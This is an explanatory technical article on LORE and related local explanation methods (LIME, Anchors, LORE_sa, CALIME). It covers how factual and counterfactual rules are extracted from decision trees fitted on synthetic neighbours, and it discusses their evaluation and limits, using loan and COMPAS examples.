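# Local rules and counterfactual rules from decision trees fitted on synthetic neighbours: LORE and related methods

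## Explaining a single decision with a rule

LORE (LOcal Rule-based Explanations) explains a single decision of a machine-learning classifier. It produces an if-then rule that accounts for the decision and one or more rules describing changes to the case that would have reversed it. Riccardo Guidotti, Anna Monreale, Salvatore Ruggieri, Dino Pedreschi, Franco Turini and Fosca Giannotti, of the University of Pisa and Italy's National Research Council, proposed it in 2018 in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*.

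A classifier takes the recorded features of a case and returns one of a fixed set of classes. A bank's classifier might take an applicant's age, job, income and car ownership and return "grant" or "deny". If it learned to do this from past loans, it may consist of a hundred decision trees that vote, or of thousands of numerical weights, and a person would learn little from reading them. Guidotti and colleagues call a classifier a black box when its internals are unknown to the observer, or known but not interpretable by humans. By this definition, both a neural network and a confidential hand-written program can be black boxes.

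LORE submits cases to the black box and uses only its answers. Its inventors assume that it can make as many of these queries as it needs, and they give a court case and a company testing its own product as examples. A refused applicant can seldom make that many queries, so in practice the bank, an auditor or a court's expert would have to run the method.

### Global and local explanations

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues work through an example in *Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Black-Box Decision Making*, the journal version of the LORE paper. In the example, a bank's classifier refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 and no car.

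A global explanation describes how the classifier treats everybody. It can be built by querying the black box on a large sample and fitting a simpler, readable model to its decisions, but a model small enough to read tends to miss much of what the black box does. A local explanation covers only the clerk and people much like the clerk. Many local methods fit a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box only near one input. To train it, the method generates synthetic cases that resemble the clerk (such as a 23-year-old clerk with an income of 850, or the same person with a car) and labels each one with the black box's decision. These cases form the neighbourhood. The surrogate may be wrong about a 60-year-old surgeon without making the clerk's explanation any less accurate.

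### Why a decision tree yields rules

LORE's local surrogate is a decision tree. A tree starts at a root, which holds a test on one feature, such as "age at most 25". Each outcome of this split condition leads to a further test or to a leaf, and the leaf holds a class. To classify a case, one starts at the root and follows the outcomes down to a leaf. The tree in the journal paper has seven leaves:

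| Conditions from root to leaf | Decision |
|---|---|
| age ≤ 25, job = clerk, income ≤ 900 | deny |
| age ≤ 25, job = clerk, income > 900 | grant |
| age ≤ 17, job = employer | deny |
| 17 < age ≤ 25, job = employer | grant |
| age > 25, income ≤ 1500, car = no | deny |
| age > 25, income ≤ 1500, car = yes | grant |
| age > 25, income > 1500 | grant |

Every test in the tree has exactly one outcome for a given case, so every case follows one path. All the cases that meet the conditions on a path therefore reach the same leaf and get the same class. Joining the conditions with "and" and putting the class after "then" turns the path into a rule.

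The clerk follows the first path, which gives the factual rule: if age is at most 25, the job is clerk and income is at most 900, then deny. Car ownership does not appear in the rule because the tree never tests it on that path. A counterfactual rule is a path that ends in a different class, chosen because the case violates few of its conditions. The second path is a counterfactual rule for the clerk, who violates only its income condition, so we can add to the explanation that an income above 900 would have led to a grant.

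Such a rule holds exactly for the tree but only approximately for the black box. A leaf usually contains some training cases of the other class, and the tree returns the more common one. In *REASONX*, a paper on a tool for querying decision trees with logical constraints, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) point out that the share of the more common class in a surrogate tree's leaf estimates how often the black box would agree with the tree there. They add that trees are easy to understand only while they are small.

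### LIME and Anchors

Two earlier methods by the same three researchers are LORE's usual points of comparison. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME alters the case at random many times, queries the black box on each altered version, and gives each version a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. It then fits a linear model *g* that keeps the weighted squared error small:

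Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here *f(z)* is the black box's output for the altered case *z*, typically a probability, and *z′* is the same case in a form that people can read, such as a list of which words a text contains. *D* is the distance from the original case *x*, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as *D* grows. A cap on the number of features keeps the result short. The user receives a list of features with weights and has to interpret them. In one credit case, LIME put a weight of 0.11 on the duration of the loan, which Guidotti and colleagues take to mean that with a longer duration, the prediction would have moved on average 0.11 towards the other class. LIME's inventors concede that if the black box is highly non-linear even near the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

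Two years later, *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) raised another problem with linear explanations, that a list of weights does not show which cases it applies to. The word "not" may push a sentiment classifier towards "positive" in "not bad", and a user may wrongly expect the same effect in "not good". *Anchors* instead explains a decision with a rule, called an anchor. While the rule's conditions hold, changes to the other features almost never alter the decision. The search begins with an empty rule, which applies to every case, and adds one condition at a time. To judge a candidate, the algorithm samples cases that satisfy it and counts how often the black box repeats the original decision. It accepts a rule when it is confident that this rate reaches a threshold (95% in the paper), and among the acceptable rules it prefers the one that applies most widely. It uses most of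 its queries to distinguish between the best candidates. For a model of loans on the Lending Club website, one anchor was that a FICO score (an American credit rating) of 649 or less meant a bad loan. An anchor has no counterfactual part, so a refused applicant learns what is enough for a refusal but not what would reverse it.

### Fidelity, precision and coverage

Suppose a method generates 1,000 synthetic applicants around the clerk. If the tree and the black box agree on 960 of them, the tree's fidelity on that set is 0.96. If 200 of the 1,000 satisfy the factual rule's conditions, the rule's coverage is 0.20, and if the black box refuses 190 of those 200, its precision is 0.95. High fidelity does not guarantee high precision, because fidelity describes the whole tree and precision describes only one rule. If all 40 disagreements fell among the 200 applicants that the rule covers, fidelity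 would still be 0.96, but the rule's precision would drop to 0.80.

Fidelity and precision measure how closely an explanation agrees with the black box, and coverage measures how many cases a rule applies to. None of the three measures whether the black box correctly predicts who will repay.

All three also depend on which inputs they are measured over, and papers use different sets. Ribeiro and colleagues define coverage over the distribution of altered cases. Guidotti and colleagues measured coverage over the real cases they set out to explain, but precision over the synthetic neighbourhood. A survey, *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), describes an anchor's coverage as a count over the entire dataset. Coverage values from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

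### The assumption behind local methods

If each applicant is a point in a space with one axis per feature, the decision boundary separates the applicants that the black box accepts from those it refuses. LIME, Anchors and LORE all assume that this boundary may be arbitrarily complicated overall but is often simple near any one point, so a few split conditions or one straight line can describe it well enough there.

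*Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues, 2018) argues that a black box that generalises well should have simple boundaries around many points. If the boundaries were complicated around every training case, the black box would probably be overfitting, that is, following accidents of its training data, and would generalise badly. This seems reasonable, but it is an argument about the data as a whole. A good model can still have complicated boundaries in some regions, and the clerk can't tell from this argument whether the refusal came from one of them.

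Some direct evidence comes from State and colleagues, who fitted trees of at most three levels to black boxes on five datasets of income and credit records, once globally and once around individual cases. The local trees gave shorter factual rules on all five datasets. On Adult Income, their rules averaged 1.3 conditions, against 3.0 for the global tree. The local trees also had higher fidelity on four datasets, with the largest gap on South German Credit (0.95 against 0.77), but lower fidelity on Give Me Some Credit (0.87 against 0.98). The comparison slightly favours the local trees, since each only has to match the black box near one case, but the assumption is precisely that this task is easier. In the original LORE experiments, Guidotti and colleagues also report simpler local trees. On records from COMPAS, a system that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending, the local trees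 had an average depth of under five levels, against twelve for a single global tree.

The assumption can also fail. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a man whom an income classifier placed above $50,000 with a probability of only 0.57. Almost any change to his record flipped the prediction, and his anchor needed conditions on nine of the record's twelve features. Such a rule is accurate, but it covers hardly anyone else and shows little more than that he is near the decision boundary.

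Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) identify a more basic limit in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. They ask what a person can infer about a model from an explanation, given what they already know about the type of model. An explanation counts as informative if, on some finite sample of cases, it rules out a pattern of predictions that the decision alone left open. They prove that an anchor with precision below 1 rules out no such pattern if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. A deep enough tree can have arbitrarily small leaves, so it can make any predictions on a finite sample and still satisfy the anchor at exactly the stated precision.

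The same holds for a counterfactual that is not guaranteed to be the closest point with a different outcome. Both kinds of explanation become informative once the depth of the tree has a known limit. An anchor with a precision of exactly 1 is informative even without such a limit, because it marks out a region where the decision never changes. The clerk can therefore draw conclusions about the bank's model from a rule with 95% precision only with some other reason to think that the model is fairly simple, since the local methods assume this simplicity and their output does not establish it.

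### What LORE added

Guidotti and colleagues claimed two advances over LIME and Anchors, the first of which is that LORE deliberately searches for neighbours on both sides of the decision boundary. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates candidates, to collect one group of close neighbours that receive the clerk's decision and an equally large group that receive the opposite one. LIME generates its neighbours at random, without regard to how the black box's decisions are distributed among them. If the black box refuses nearly all of the clerk's synthetic neighbours, a surrogate that refuses everyone will match it almost perfectly but contain no path to a grant. Something like this happened in the South German Credit experiment of State and colleagues, whose local trees had a fidelity of 0.95 but gave a counterfactual rule for only 65% of the cases. They attribute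 the shortfall to neighbourhoods too narrow to cross the boundary.

The second advance is the counterfactual rule, which describes a whole region of cases with a different outcome, here young clerks with an income above 900. LORE extracts it from the same tree as the factual rule. Sandra Wachter and colleagues had already proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017, but their method searches for the nearest case with a different outcome and so yields a single example, such as the same clerk with an income of 901.

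Guidotti and colleagues print the output of LIME, Anchor and LORE for one person in a German credit dataset, whom the black box put in class 0. LIME gave a list of weights, including 0.11 for the loan's duration. The anchor had two conditions, a "critical account" in the credit history and a duration of at most 18 months. LORE's factual rule had four conditions, which were a credit amount above 836, home ownership, no other debtors and the critical account. Its counterfactual rules put the person in class 1 if the amount were 836 or less, or if the credit history were "all paid back". Pedreschi and colleagues reprint the case with the inequality signs on the amount reversed, so the direction of that condition is uncertain. The loan's duration appears in the first two explanations but not in LORE's, and the outputs don't show which explanation is closest to what the black box does.

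The value of a counterfactual rule also depends on who reads it. For one COMPAS defendant with a high risk score, Guidotti and colleagues give two changes that would lower the score: being over 40, or being white. The defendant cannot act on either, but the second gives a judge reason to suspect that the system is biased against black defendants.

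## Generating the neighbours and fitting the tree

LORE generates the clerk's neighbours rather than taking them from the bank's past applications. Guidotti and colleagues assume that whoever runs the method may not have the black box's training data, and if the black box is a hand-written program, there is none. LORE's genetic algorithm imitates natural selection by using a score to select which candidates survive into the next generation.

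### The search step by step

For the clerk, whose record has four features (age, job, income and car ownership), the 2018 version of the search works like this:

1. Fill the population with identical copies of the clerk's record.
2. Select the candidates with the highest scores.
3. Cross over about half of them. The algorithm takes two parents, picks two features at random as crossover points, and swaps the parents' values there.
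4. Mutate about a fifth of the candidates. Mutation replaces some of a candidate's values with random draws from the observed distribution of each feature. If 40% of the applicants on record own a car, a mutated "car" value becomes "yes" 40% of the time.
5. Query the black box on the new candidates, score them, and return to step 2. After ten generations, keep the best candidates as neighbours.

The first round of crossover changes nothing because all the parents are identical. Mutation introduces all the variety, and crossover then combines the mutated features. If mutation gives one candidate a car and another an income of 950, their offspring may have both.

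In their experiments, Guidotti and colleagues took the observed distributions from the test set, which held the cases they were about to explain. LORE therefore does not need the black box's training data, but an auditor still needs a sample of applicants, or at least the range of values each feature can take.

LORE runs its search twice, once for close neighbours that the black box also refuses and once for those it would approve for the loan, because a single search could easily stay on the clerk's side of the decision boundary. Each run supplies half of the neighbourhood.

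### Scoring a neighbour

The two runs differ only in their fitness function, the formula that scores a candidate. For the clerk *x*, a candidate *z* and the black box *b*, the functions are:

F₌(z) = I[b(z) = b(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − I[z = x]

F≠(z) = I[b(z) ≠ b(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − I[z = x]

*I* equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first term gives a point for landing on the wanted side of the boundary, the second adds up to one more point for closeness, and the third takes a point away from exact copies of the clerk. The distance *d* has to combine categories such as job with numbers such as income:

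d(x, z) = (h/m) · SM(x, z) + ((m − h)/m) · NE(x, z)

Here *m* is the number of features and *h* is the number of categorical ones. *SM*, the simple matching distance, is the share of categorical features on which the two cases differ. *NE* is a Euclidean distance over continuous features, normalised to lie between 0 and 1.

One candidate might be a clerk with a car, slightly older than the original and with a slightly higher income. One of the two categorical features differs, so the matching distance is 0.5. If the Euclidean distance is 0.1, then *d* = (2/4)(0.5) + (2/4)(0.1) = 0.30, and the closeness term is 0.70. If the black box refuses this candidate too, the candidate scores 1.70 in the same-decision run and 0.70 in the other. If the black box grants the loan, the candidate scores 0.70 in the same-decision run and 1.70 in the other.

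The car accounts for 0.25 of that 0.30 distance. With so few features, any change of category adds a lot to the distance, so the search will tend to select neighbours who differ from the clerk in age and income.

These scores rank every candidate with the wanted decision above every candidate without it, regardless of distance. Candidates without the wanted decision are ranked only by their closeness to the applicant being explained. Until the opposite-decision run finds its first approved candidate, a refused candidate who was nearly approved scores no higher for it, and the search has to cross the decision boundary by chance.

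### The revised score in LORE_sa

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2022), in *Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules*, changed the score as part of LORE_sa, a successor to LORE that merges trees from several neighbourhoods and accepts limits on which features may change. LORE_sa minimises its scores, so low is good:

C₌(z) = d(x, z) + l(p(x), p(z))

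C≠(z) = d(x, z) + 1 − l(p(x), p(z))

Both scores are infinite if *z* is a copy of *x*, which rules out copies. *p* is the list of probabilities that the black box assigns to the classes, and *l* is the cosine distance between two such lists, which is 0 when they are proportional and grows as they diverge. If the black box returns only a class, *l* is 0 when the two classes are the same and 1 when they differ.

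The probabilities help the search before it reaches the boundary. Suppose the black box gives the clerk a 90% probability of refusal, and two candidates at distance 0.30 have refusal probabilities of 90% and 60%. The black box refuses both, so both would score 0.70 in the opposite-decision run of 2018. In LORE_sa they score 1.30 and about 1.19, and the search favours the second, which is closer to a grant.

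The drawback of this change is that the opposite-decision run can rank a refused applicant above one who gets the loan. An applicant at distance 0.40 who gets the loan, with a refusal probability of 40%, scores about 1.04 in that run. A near-copy of the clerk at distance 0.01, refused with the same 90% probability, ranks ahead with a lower score of 1.01. Under the 2018 formula, the applicant who gets the loan would have ranked ahead, with 1.60 against 0.99. Guidotti and colleagues write that pooling the two runs guarantees a balanced neighbourhood, but with this score that isn't strictly true for a black box whose probabilities change slowly around the case.

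Both versions aim to place many neighbours near the boundary. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, argued that a local surrogate should learn from samples centred on the relevant part of the boundary rather than on the case itself, because samples around the case may miss the boundary the explanation should describe. The 2022 paper cites this argument and claims that its two fitness functions have the same effect. It plots neighbours for a random forest with two features, where the genetic neighbours cluster around the boundary and uniformly random ones spread evenly.

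### Settings and tree fitting

| Setting | LORE (2018) | LORE_sa (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Generations | 10 | 20 |
| Neighbours | about 1,000 in total | 500 on each side |
| Crossover probability | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Mutation probability | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Neighbourhoods per case | 1 | 5 |
| Tree algorithm | C4.5 | CART |

The 2018 paper calls LORE parameter-free, in contrast to LIME, whose user must choose the number of features in the explanation. LORE's user has no parameters to set, but Guidotti and colleagues had to choose the values in the table. They chose ten generations after trials on the German credit data, where the fitness scores and the size of the trees levelled off at about that point. On the same data, the number of neighbours hardly affected fidelity, but it did affect how often the tree agreed with the black box on the case being explained. They chose 1,000 neighbours as a compromise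 between this agreement and running time.

LORE_sa was tested on COMPAS by varying one setting at a time. The quality measures levelled off after ten generations. The factual rules grew noticeably longer with more than 1,000 neighbours, while the other measures improved little. The crossover probability affected only rule length. More mutation was associated with shorter rules but also lower coverage.

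Once the neighbours have labels, the algorithm fits the tree as in ordinary machine learning, except that the labels are the black box's decisions instead of real outcomes. It starts with all the neighbours at the root, compares possible split conditions, and keeps the one that best separates refusals from grants. It then repeats this within each branch until a stopping rule applies. The 2018 C4.5 implementation can give a categorical feature one branch per value, so a single test on "job" may produce separate branches for clerks, employers and others. CART only makes two-way splits, so it may need several tests to make the same distinction.

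A tree can fit its neighbourhood well and still misclassify the clerk. Its factual rule would then explain a decision that the black box did not make. In the 2018 experiments, the tree and the black box gave different predictions for the case being explained nearly 4% of the time. LORE_sa checks for this mismatch and starts again if it finds one, which happened in 0.4% of cases.

The group's software differs from both papers. In KDD Lab's *Source code for lore_sa.neighgen.genetic*, the search runs for 30 generations by default and maximises an equally weighted sum of feature similarity and class similarity. It compares predicted classes rather than their probabilities, and its default scoring does not penalise copies of the case. It picks parents by tournament, drawing three candidates at random and keeping the best. After the two runs, a further step rebalances the classes. With its default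 settings, the library is therefore a third variant that the published ablations do not directly describe.

### Evidence for the genetic search

In 2018, Guidotti and colleagues compared the genetic search with four simpler ways of building a neighbourhood, averaging results over three datasets (Adult, COMPAS and German credit) and several black boxes. The first used the 100 test cases closest to the case being explained. The second added random synthetic cases to these. The third reduced the second set with a standard instance-selection procedure, and the fourth balanced its classes by repeating randomly chosen cases of the rarer class (random oversampling).

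| Neighbourhood | Agreement on the case itself | Fidelity | Fidelity under the factual rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | .962 | .993 | .959 |
| 100 nearest real cases | .924 | .855 | .894 |
| Nearest cases plus random ones | .946 | .904 | .920 |
| The same, thinned out | .916 | .869 | .870 |
| The same, balanced by oversampling | .968 | .965 | .953 |

The genetic search scored highest on both fidelity measures, and its counterfactual instances worked clearly more often. But oversampling achieved most of the same improvement and was slightly ahead in agreement on the case itself. Balancing the classes alone raised fidelity from .904 to .965, so a good part of the genetic search's advantage over plain random neighbours probably comes from having both decisions well represented, which doesn't require a genetic algorithm.

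The five trees' fidelity scores are also hard to compare, because Guidotti and colleagues measured each tree on the neighbours it was trained on. A tree may reproduce 1,000 tightly packed synthetic cases more easily than 100 scattered real ones, whatever its accuracy around the clerk. Testing all five trees on the same cases near each applicant would have separated the quality of the trees from the difficulty of their neighbourhoods.

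The 2022 paper ran a second ablation, in which a version of LORE_sa generated its neighbours purely at random. One of the measures was the silhouette, borrowed from cluster analysis. It takes the case's average distance to neighbours with the other decision, subtracts the average distance to neighbours with the same decision, and divides by the larger of the two. These are the averages for three kinds of black box:

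| Black box | Generation | Silhouette | Fidelity | Coverage | Precision | Conditions in rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep neural network | genetic | .61 | .99 | .55 | 1.00 | 6.96 |
| | random | .25 | .85 | .83 | .85 | 3.46 |
| Neural network | genetic | .50 | .99 | .32 | .99 | 6.93 |
| | random | .40 | .88 | .83 | .87 | 3.09 |
| Random forest | genetic | .69 | .97 | .36 | .98 | 3.36 |
| | random | .57 | .76 | .67 | .78 | 3.26 |

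Genetic neighbours gave higher fidelity and precision throughout. Random neighbours gave rules that covered more of the neighbourhood, and for the two neural networks these rules were less than half as long as those from genetic neighbours. Guidotti and colleagues attributed this to a cruder approximation of the boundary, which is consistent with the lower precision. Another possible reason is that random neighbours often share a single decision, and a short rule can cover most of such a set. The difference in length varied by dataset, with genetic neighbours giving shorter rules on Adult (3.74 conditions against 4.67) and German credit (0.98 against 1.29) but longer ones on COMPAS (4.97 against 3.84).

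I would put less weight on the silhouette.

A neighbourhood whose two halves are equally close to the clerk would score 0, even though LORE is meant to find close neighbours on both sides.

The choice of distance function seems to matter less than the balance of the neighbourhood. In 2018, replacing the normalised Euclidean distance with the cosine distance on German credit raised fidelity from .967 to .976 but lowered agreement on the case itself from .966 to .938. Guidotti and colleagues suggest that the tree smooths out such differences because it turns individual neighbours into broad conditions. In the larger 2022 test, fidelity and precision also barely changed, but coverage varied more. On the FICO credit data, rules covered 40% of the neighbourhood with the Euclidean distance, 39% with cosine, and 19% with the normalised mean deviation.

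State and colleagues, including two of LORE's inventors, Ruggieri and Turini, later used randomly generated neighbours instead of a genetic search for the local trees in REASONX. Users can also supply their own generator.

### Queries and running time

The algorithm needs the black box's prediction for every candidate. With 500 candidates per run, ten generations and two runs, the 2018 settings require up to 10,000 queries per explanation. LORE_sa doubles the generations and builds five neighbourhoods, which raises the maximum to 100,000. The actual number is lower if the software stores the predictions for candidates that pass unchanged into the next generation. For black boxes that limit the number of queries, the 2022 paper suggests active learning as future work, so that the algorithm queries only the cases expected to be most informative.

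Generating neighbours took over 90% of LORE_sa's running time. For a support vector machine, LORE_sa took about 8 seconds per explanation on COMPAS and 62 seconds on Adult, while LIME took 1.5 and 3 seconds. Across all datasets and black boxes, LORE_sa averaged more than five minutes per explanation. The ten genetic searches behind each explanation are independent, so they could run in parallel on a computer with enough processors.

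### What balanced classes hide

Using equal numbers of refusals and grants makes it easier to fit the tree to the boundary, but it doesn't reflect how common each decision is among people like the clerk. Even if the bank refuses 95% of real applicants similar to the clerk, half of LORE's synthetic neighbours will be grants.

Balancing the classes distorts the precision figures attached to the rules. Suppose a "grant" leaf contains 90 granted neighbours and 10 refused ones, an apparent precision of 90%. If the real proportions are 5% grants and 95% refusals, each grant should count for 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and each refusal for 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, assuming that the synthetic cases are otherwise typical of their class. The weighted totals are then 9 grants and 19 refusals, and the precision drops to about 32%. For a "refuse" leaf, the same correction raises the precision from 90% to over 99%. A clerk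 who reads "90% of such applicants get the loan" off the tree could be badly misled, even though the split condition may be in the right place.

### Implausible neighbours

Mutation draws each feature separately. LORE_sa explicitly assumes that features are independent, and its inventors acknowledge that the synthetic cases may ignore correlations such as the one between age and education. *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Cinquini and Guidotti, 2022) gives an example for LIME that also applies here, in which a bank refuses a 24-year-old with a high-school education and the neighbourhood includes a 24-year-old with a PhD.

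The tree has a limited number of splits, and any it uses for unlikely applicants, such as 24-year-olds with PhDs, are not available for describing how the bank's model treats real applicants. This is a drawback even if the model would approve those unlikely applicants and the tree correctly reports it, as LORE is meant to explain the model rather than the world.

The classifier's answers in such regions may also mean little, because it has to return a class for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, show this with a forest of three trees that was 98% accurate on held-out data. Near one case, they found a small pocket that the forest assigned to the other class, although it contained no training cases of that class. They call a counterfactual instance unjustified if no continuous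 path connects it to a correctly classified training case of its class without crossing a decision boundary, and they found a high risk of such instances on several datasets. LORE's opposite-decision run looks for the nearest cases with a different outcome, so it would favour such a pocket whenever one lay closer than the main boundary.

Some impossible neighbours come from the way software stores categories. Many programs use one-hot encoding, which turns a feature such as "job" into a set of yes-or-no columns, one per job. If crossover cuts between those columns, a child can end up with two jobs or none. *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* (2024), which presents a different tree-based method, points out that a rule requiring two categories of one feature at once is impossible to satisfy, and builds checks against this into its rules. KDD Lab's code avoids the problem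 during crossover by cutting only at the edges of each feature's block of columns. Neither measure rules out a 24-year-old with a PhD, because age and education are separate features.

Cinquini and Guidotti address dependence between features with CALIME, a version of LIME that first estimates a causal graph from real records. It learns a distribution for features with no causes in the graph and trains a regression model to predict each of the others from its causes. To make a neighbour, it changes some of the features without causes and then recomputes those that depend on them. If the graph has an arrow from age to education, CALIME can't change education while leaving age alone, and when it changes age, it recomputes education to match.

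The tests of CALIME used random forests and neural networks. On all four datasets compared, its neighbours were closer to real records than LIME's. On the red wine data, the average distance to the nearest real record fell from .234 to .092. The linear surrogate also fitted its neighbourhood better, with R² (the share of variation it explains) rising from .489 to .683 on the wine data, but only from .657 to .661 on banknotes. Each method was again evaluated on its own neighbours. Another version of LIME, which generates neighbours with a neural network, did about as well as CALIME on some of the plausibility measures.

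CALIME handles only continuous features, so it could not use the clerk's job in the loan example, and it takes about ten times as long as LIME. Its causal discovery step also assumes no hidden common causes, no selection bias and no feedback between features, and bank records may well violate these assumptions. Cinquini and Guidotti say that CALIME's generator could be plugged into LORE, but they leave this for future work.

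Other researchers have also worked on the sampling. *ABLE* (2025) notes that the quality of a LIME-style surrogate depends largely on the points it learns from, and lists CALIME, GLIME and USLIME as attempts to improve those points. In *Data-Agnostic Local Neighborhood Generation*, Guidotti and Monreale (2020) transform the data so that the same operations can perturb records of any type, and they report neighbourhoods that are realistic, compact and dense. LORE_sa, published two years later, still mutated each feature independently.

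In their systematic review, *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) conclude that existing model-agnostic counterfactual methods have no foundation in causal theory and may present spurious correlations as reasons. More realistic neighbours would answer only part of this broader objection. The tree would be fitted to applicants who could exist, but a rule such as "income above 900" would still describe how the bank's model responds to a number on a form, not what would happen to the clerk's other circumstances if he or she earned more.

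## Reading the rules from the tree, and what logic guarantees about them

After fitting a tree to the labelled neighbours, LORE extracts local and counterfactual rules from the tree's paths. Trees are simple enough that one can prove exactly what these rules guarantee about the tree's predictions. The guarantees extend to the black box only where the tree gives the same prediction.

### The explanation as a pair

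Guidotti and colleagues define an explanation *e* as a pair:

e = ⟨r, Φ⟩, where r = (p → y)

Here *r* is the factual rule. Its premise *p* is a list of split conditions joined by "and", and *y* is the black box's decision. Φ is a set of counterfactual rules, each ending in a class other than *y*. Each split condition restricts one feature to an interval. For example, "income at most 900" is the interval from minus infinity to 900, and "car = no" is an interval with a single value.

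The tree must give the case the same class as the black box does, and the case must satisfy *p*. Every rule must also be consistent with the tree, meaning the tree assigns the rule's class to every input that meets the rule's premise. The counterfactual rules must respect a set *U* of constraints on what may change. The 2018 definition had no such constraints and did not require the tree and the black box to agree on the case.

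A counterfactual rule has the premise p[δ], where δ is a set of new conditions that replace the old ones on the same features. If *p* is "age ≤ 25 and sex = male" and δ is "age > 25", then p[δ] is "age > 25 and sex = male". Guidotti and colleagues often print only δ, as in "income > 900 → grant". This is convenient for the applicant who receives it, but it isn't a valid rule for everyone. In the loan tree below, a 30-year-old with an income of 1,000 and no car meets this condition but is still refused.

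Stepin, Alonso and colleagues (2020) also combine factual and counterfactual explanations in *Generation and evaluation of factual and counterfactual explanations for decision trees*, but for trees and fuzzy rules that are themselves the classifier.

### Extracting the counterfactual rules

The factual rule needs no search, since the case follows only one path. To find the counterfactual rules, LORE counts how many conditions of a path *q* the case *x* violates:

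nf(q, x) = |{s ∈ q : x does not satisfy s}|

The letters stand for "number of falsified" conditions. LORE_sa then takes four steps:

1. List every path in the tree that ends in a different class from the case.
2. Discard the paths that break a constraint in *U*.
3. Compute nf for each remaining path.
4. Return every path that ties for the lowest value.

Because the search covers every path, the tree cannot contain a permitted path with a lower count than the ones it returns.

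The 2022 paper works through a loan example with a 22-year-old man who has an income of 800 and no car. The tree has the same shape as the one for the clerk, with sex in place of job. The man's factual rule is: if age is at most 25, sex is male and income is at most 900, then deny. Four paths lead to a grant:

| Path to "grant" | Conditions he violates | nf |
|---|---|---|
| age ≤ 25, sex = male, income > 900 | income | 1 |
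| 17 < age ≤ 25, sex = female | sex | 1 |
| age > 25, income ≤ 1500, car = yes | age, car | 2 |
| age > 25, income > 1500 | age, income | 2 |

LORE_sa keeps the first two. With his sex fixed as a constraint, it discards the second path and returns only the rule about income. (The 2018 paper prints "deny" as the outcome of both counterfactual rules in its version of the example, which must be a misprint, because it lists them as paths to the opposite decision.)

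Guidotti and colleagues treat nf as the number of features that would have to change. This is correct if the software merges repeated tests of a feature into one interval, but it can be wrong with one-hot columns. Moving from clerk to employer changes only one feature, the job, but nf would be 2 if the path tested both "clerk = no" and "employer = yes".

With more than two classes, the first step accepts any class other than the current one. A defendant with a medium risk score could therefore receive a rule that leads to a high score. Guidotti and colleagues suggest steering the search towards a preferred class, such as lower risk, as future work.

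### From a rule to a counterfactual instance

A counterfactual rule describes a region, but an applicant may prefer a concrete example. LORE builds a counterfactual instance by changing only the features that violate the rule's conditions, moving each just past the nearest bound. For the income rule, this gives a 22-year-old man with no car and an income of 900 + ε, where ε is a very small amount.

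LORE_sa submits the counterfactual instance to the black box and returns it only if the black box grants the loan. It does not check the rule this way, so the rule stays in the explanation even if its counterfactual instance fails.

The instance can fail even when the rule is mostly right, because it lies right at the tree's threshold, where a small error in the tree matters most. If the black box's real threshold is 920, an income of 901 fails, although nearly all the incomes that the rule covers would succeed. Whether a single instance succeeds or fails therefore doesn't show how well the rule matches the black box in the rest of the region.

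### Constraints on what may change

A constraint in *U* can fix a feature at its current value, or prevent it from rising or falling. For example, an applicant might fix sex and prevent age from falling. Guidotti and colleagues had already noted in 2018 that for someone aged 26, the condition "age ≤ 25" is closer than "age > 30", but nobody can become younger.

In the 2022 paper, a path passes the formal test if its conditions logically imply the constraints on the features it mentions. With sex fixed as male, the first path in the table passes because it contains "sex = male", and the second fails because it contradicts the constraint. The last two paths pass automatically because they don't mention sex, but the first ranks ahead of them on the count.

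The test seems too strict for numeric features. Suppose the man fixes his age at 22. The path with an income above 900 requires an age of at most 25, so he can satisfy it without changing his age. But an 18-year-old also satisfies that age condition, so it does not imply an age of exactly 22. Read literally, the test would reject this path and the other three, leaving him with no counterfactual rule. A looser test would require only that some input satisfy both the path and the constraints, which is closer to what actionability is supposed to mean. Guidotti and colleagues illustrate a fixed age only with the path for people over 25 with an income above 1,500, which both versions of the test reject.

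Constraints usually make the remaining counterfactual rules more demanding. On Adult, fixing age, race, sex, native country and marital status raised the average number of violated conditions from 1.3 to 2.2 and reduced the average number of rules from 2.9 to 1.8. On a dataset of bank customers, fixing only age raised the average number of violated conditions from 1.3 to 1.5 and the average number of rules from 1.4 to 1.6. The number of rules can rise because removing a single best path can leave several paths tied for second place.

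A counterfactual rule is actionable only if the list of constraints covers every feature the person cannot change. In one example, a neural network trained on the COMPAS records rated a 20-year-old man as high risk. With age, race and sex fixed, LORE_sa returned counterfactuals with either fewer prior arrests or more days between the screening and the arrest. He cannot undo past arrests either, so a complete list would have included them.

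Filtering out what the applicant can't change can also remove evidence of discrimination. Like the COMPAS rule about race, the rule "17 < age ≤ 25, sex = female → grant" is useless as advice but points to discrimination, and one query with the man's sex changed would test it. If the bank fixes sex in advance, this rule won't appear in the explanation. An auditor would do better to extract the rules without constraints first and apply the constraints only to the advice.

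Checking constraints this simple is easy, but Guidotti and colleagues note that conditions involving several features at once, such as income relative to loan amount, might need an automatic theorem prover. REASONX addresses the same problem with a dedicated constraint language.

### What the factual rule guarantees

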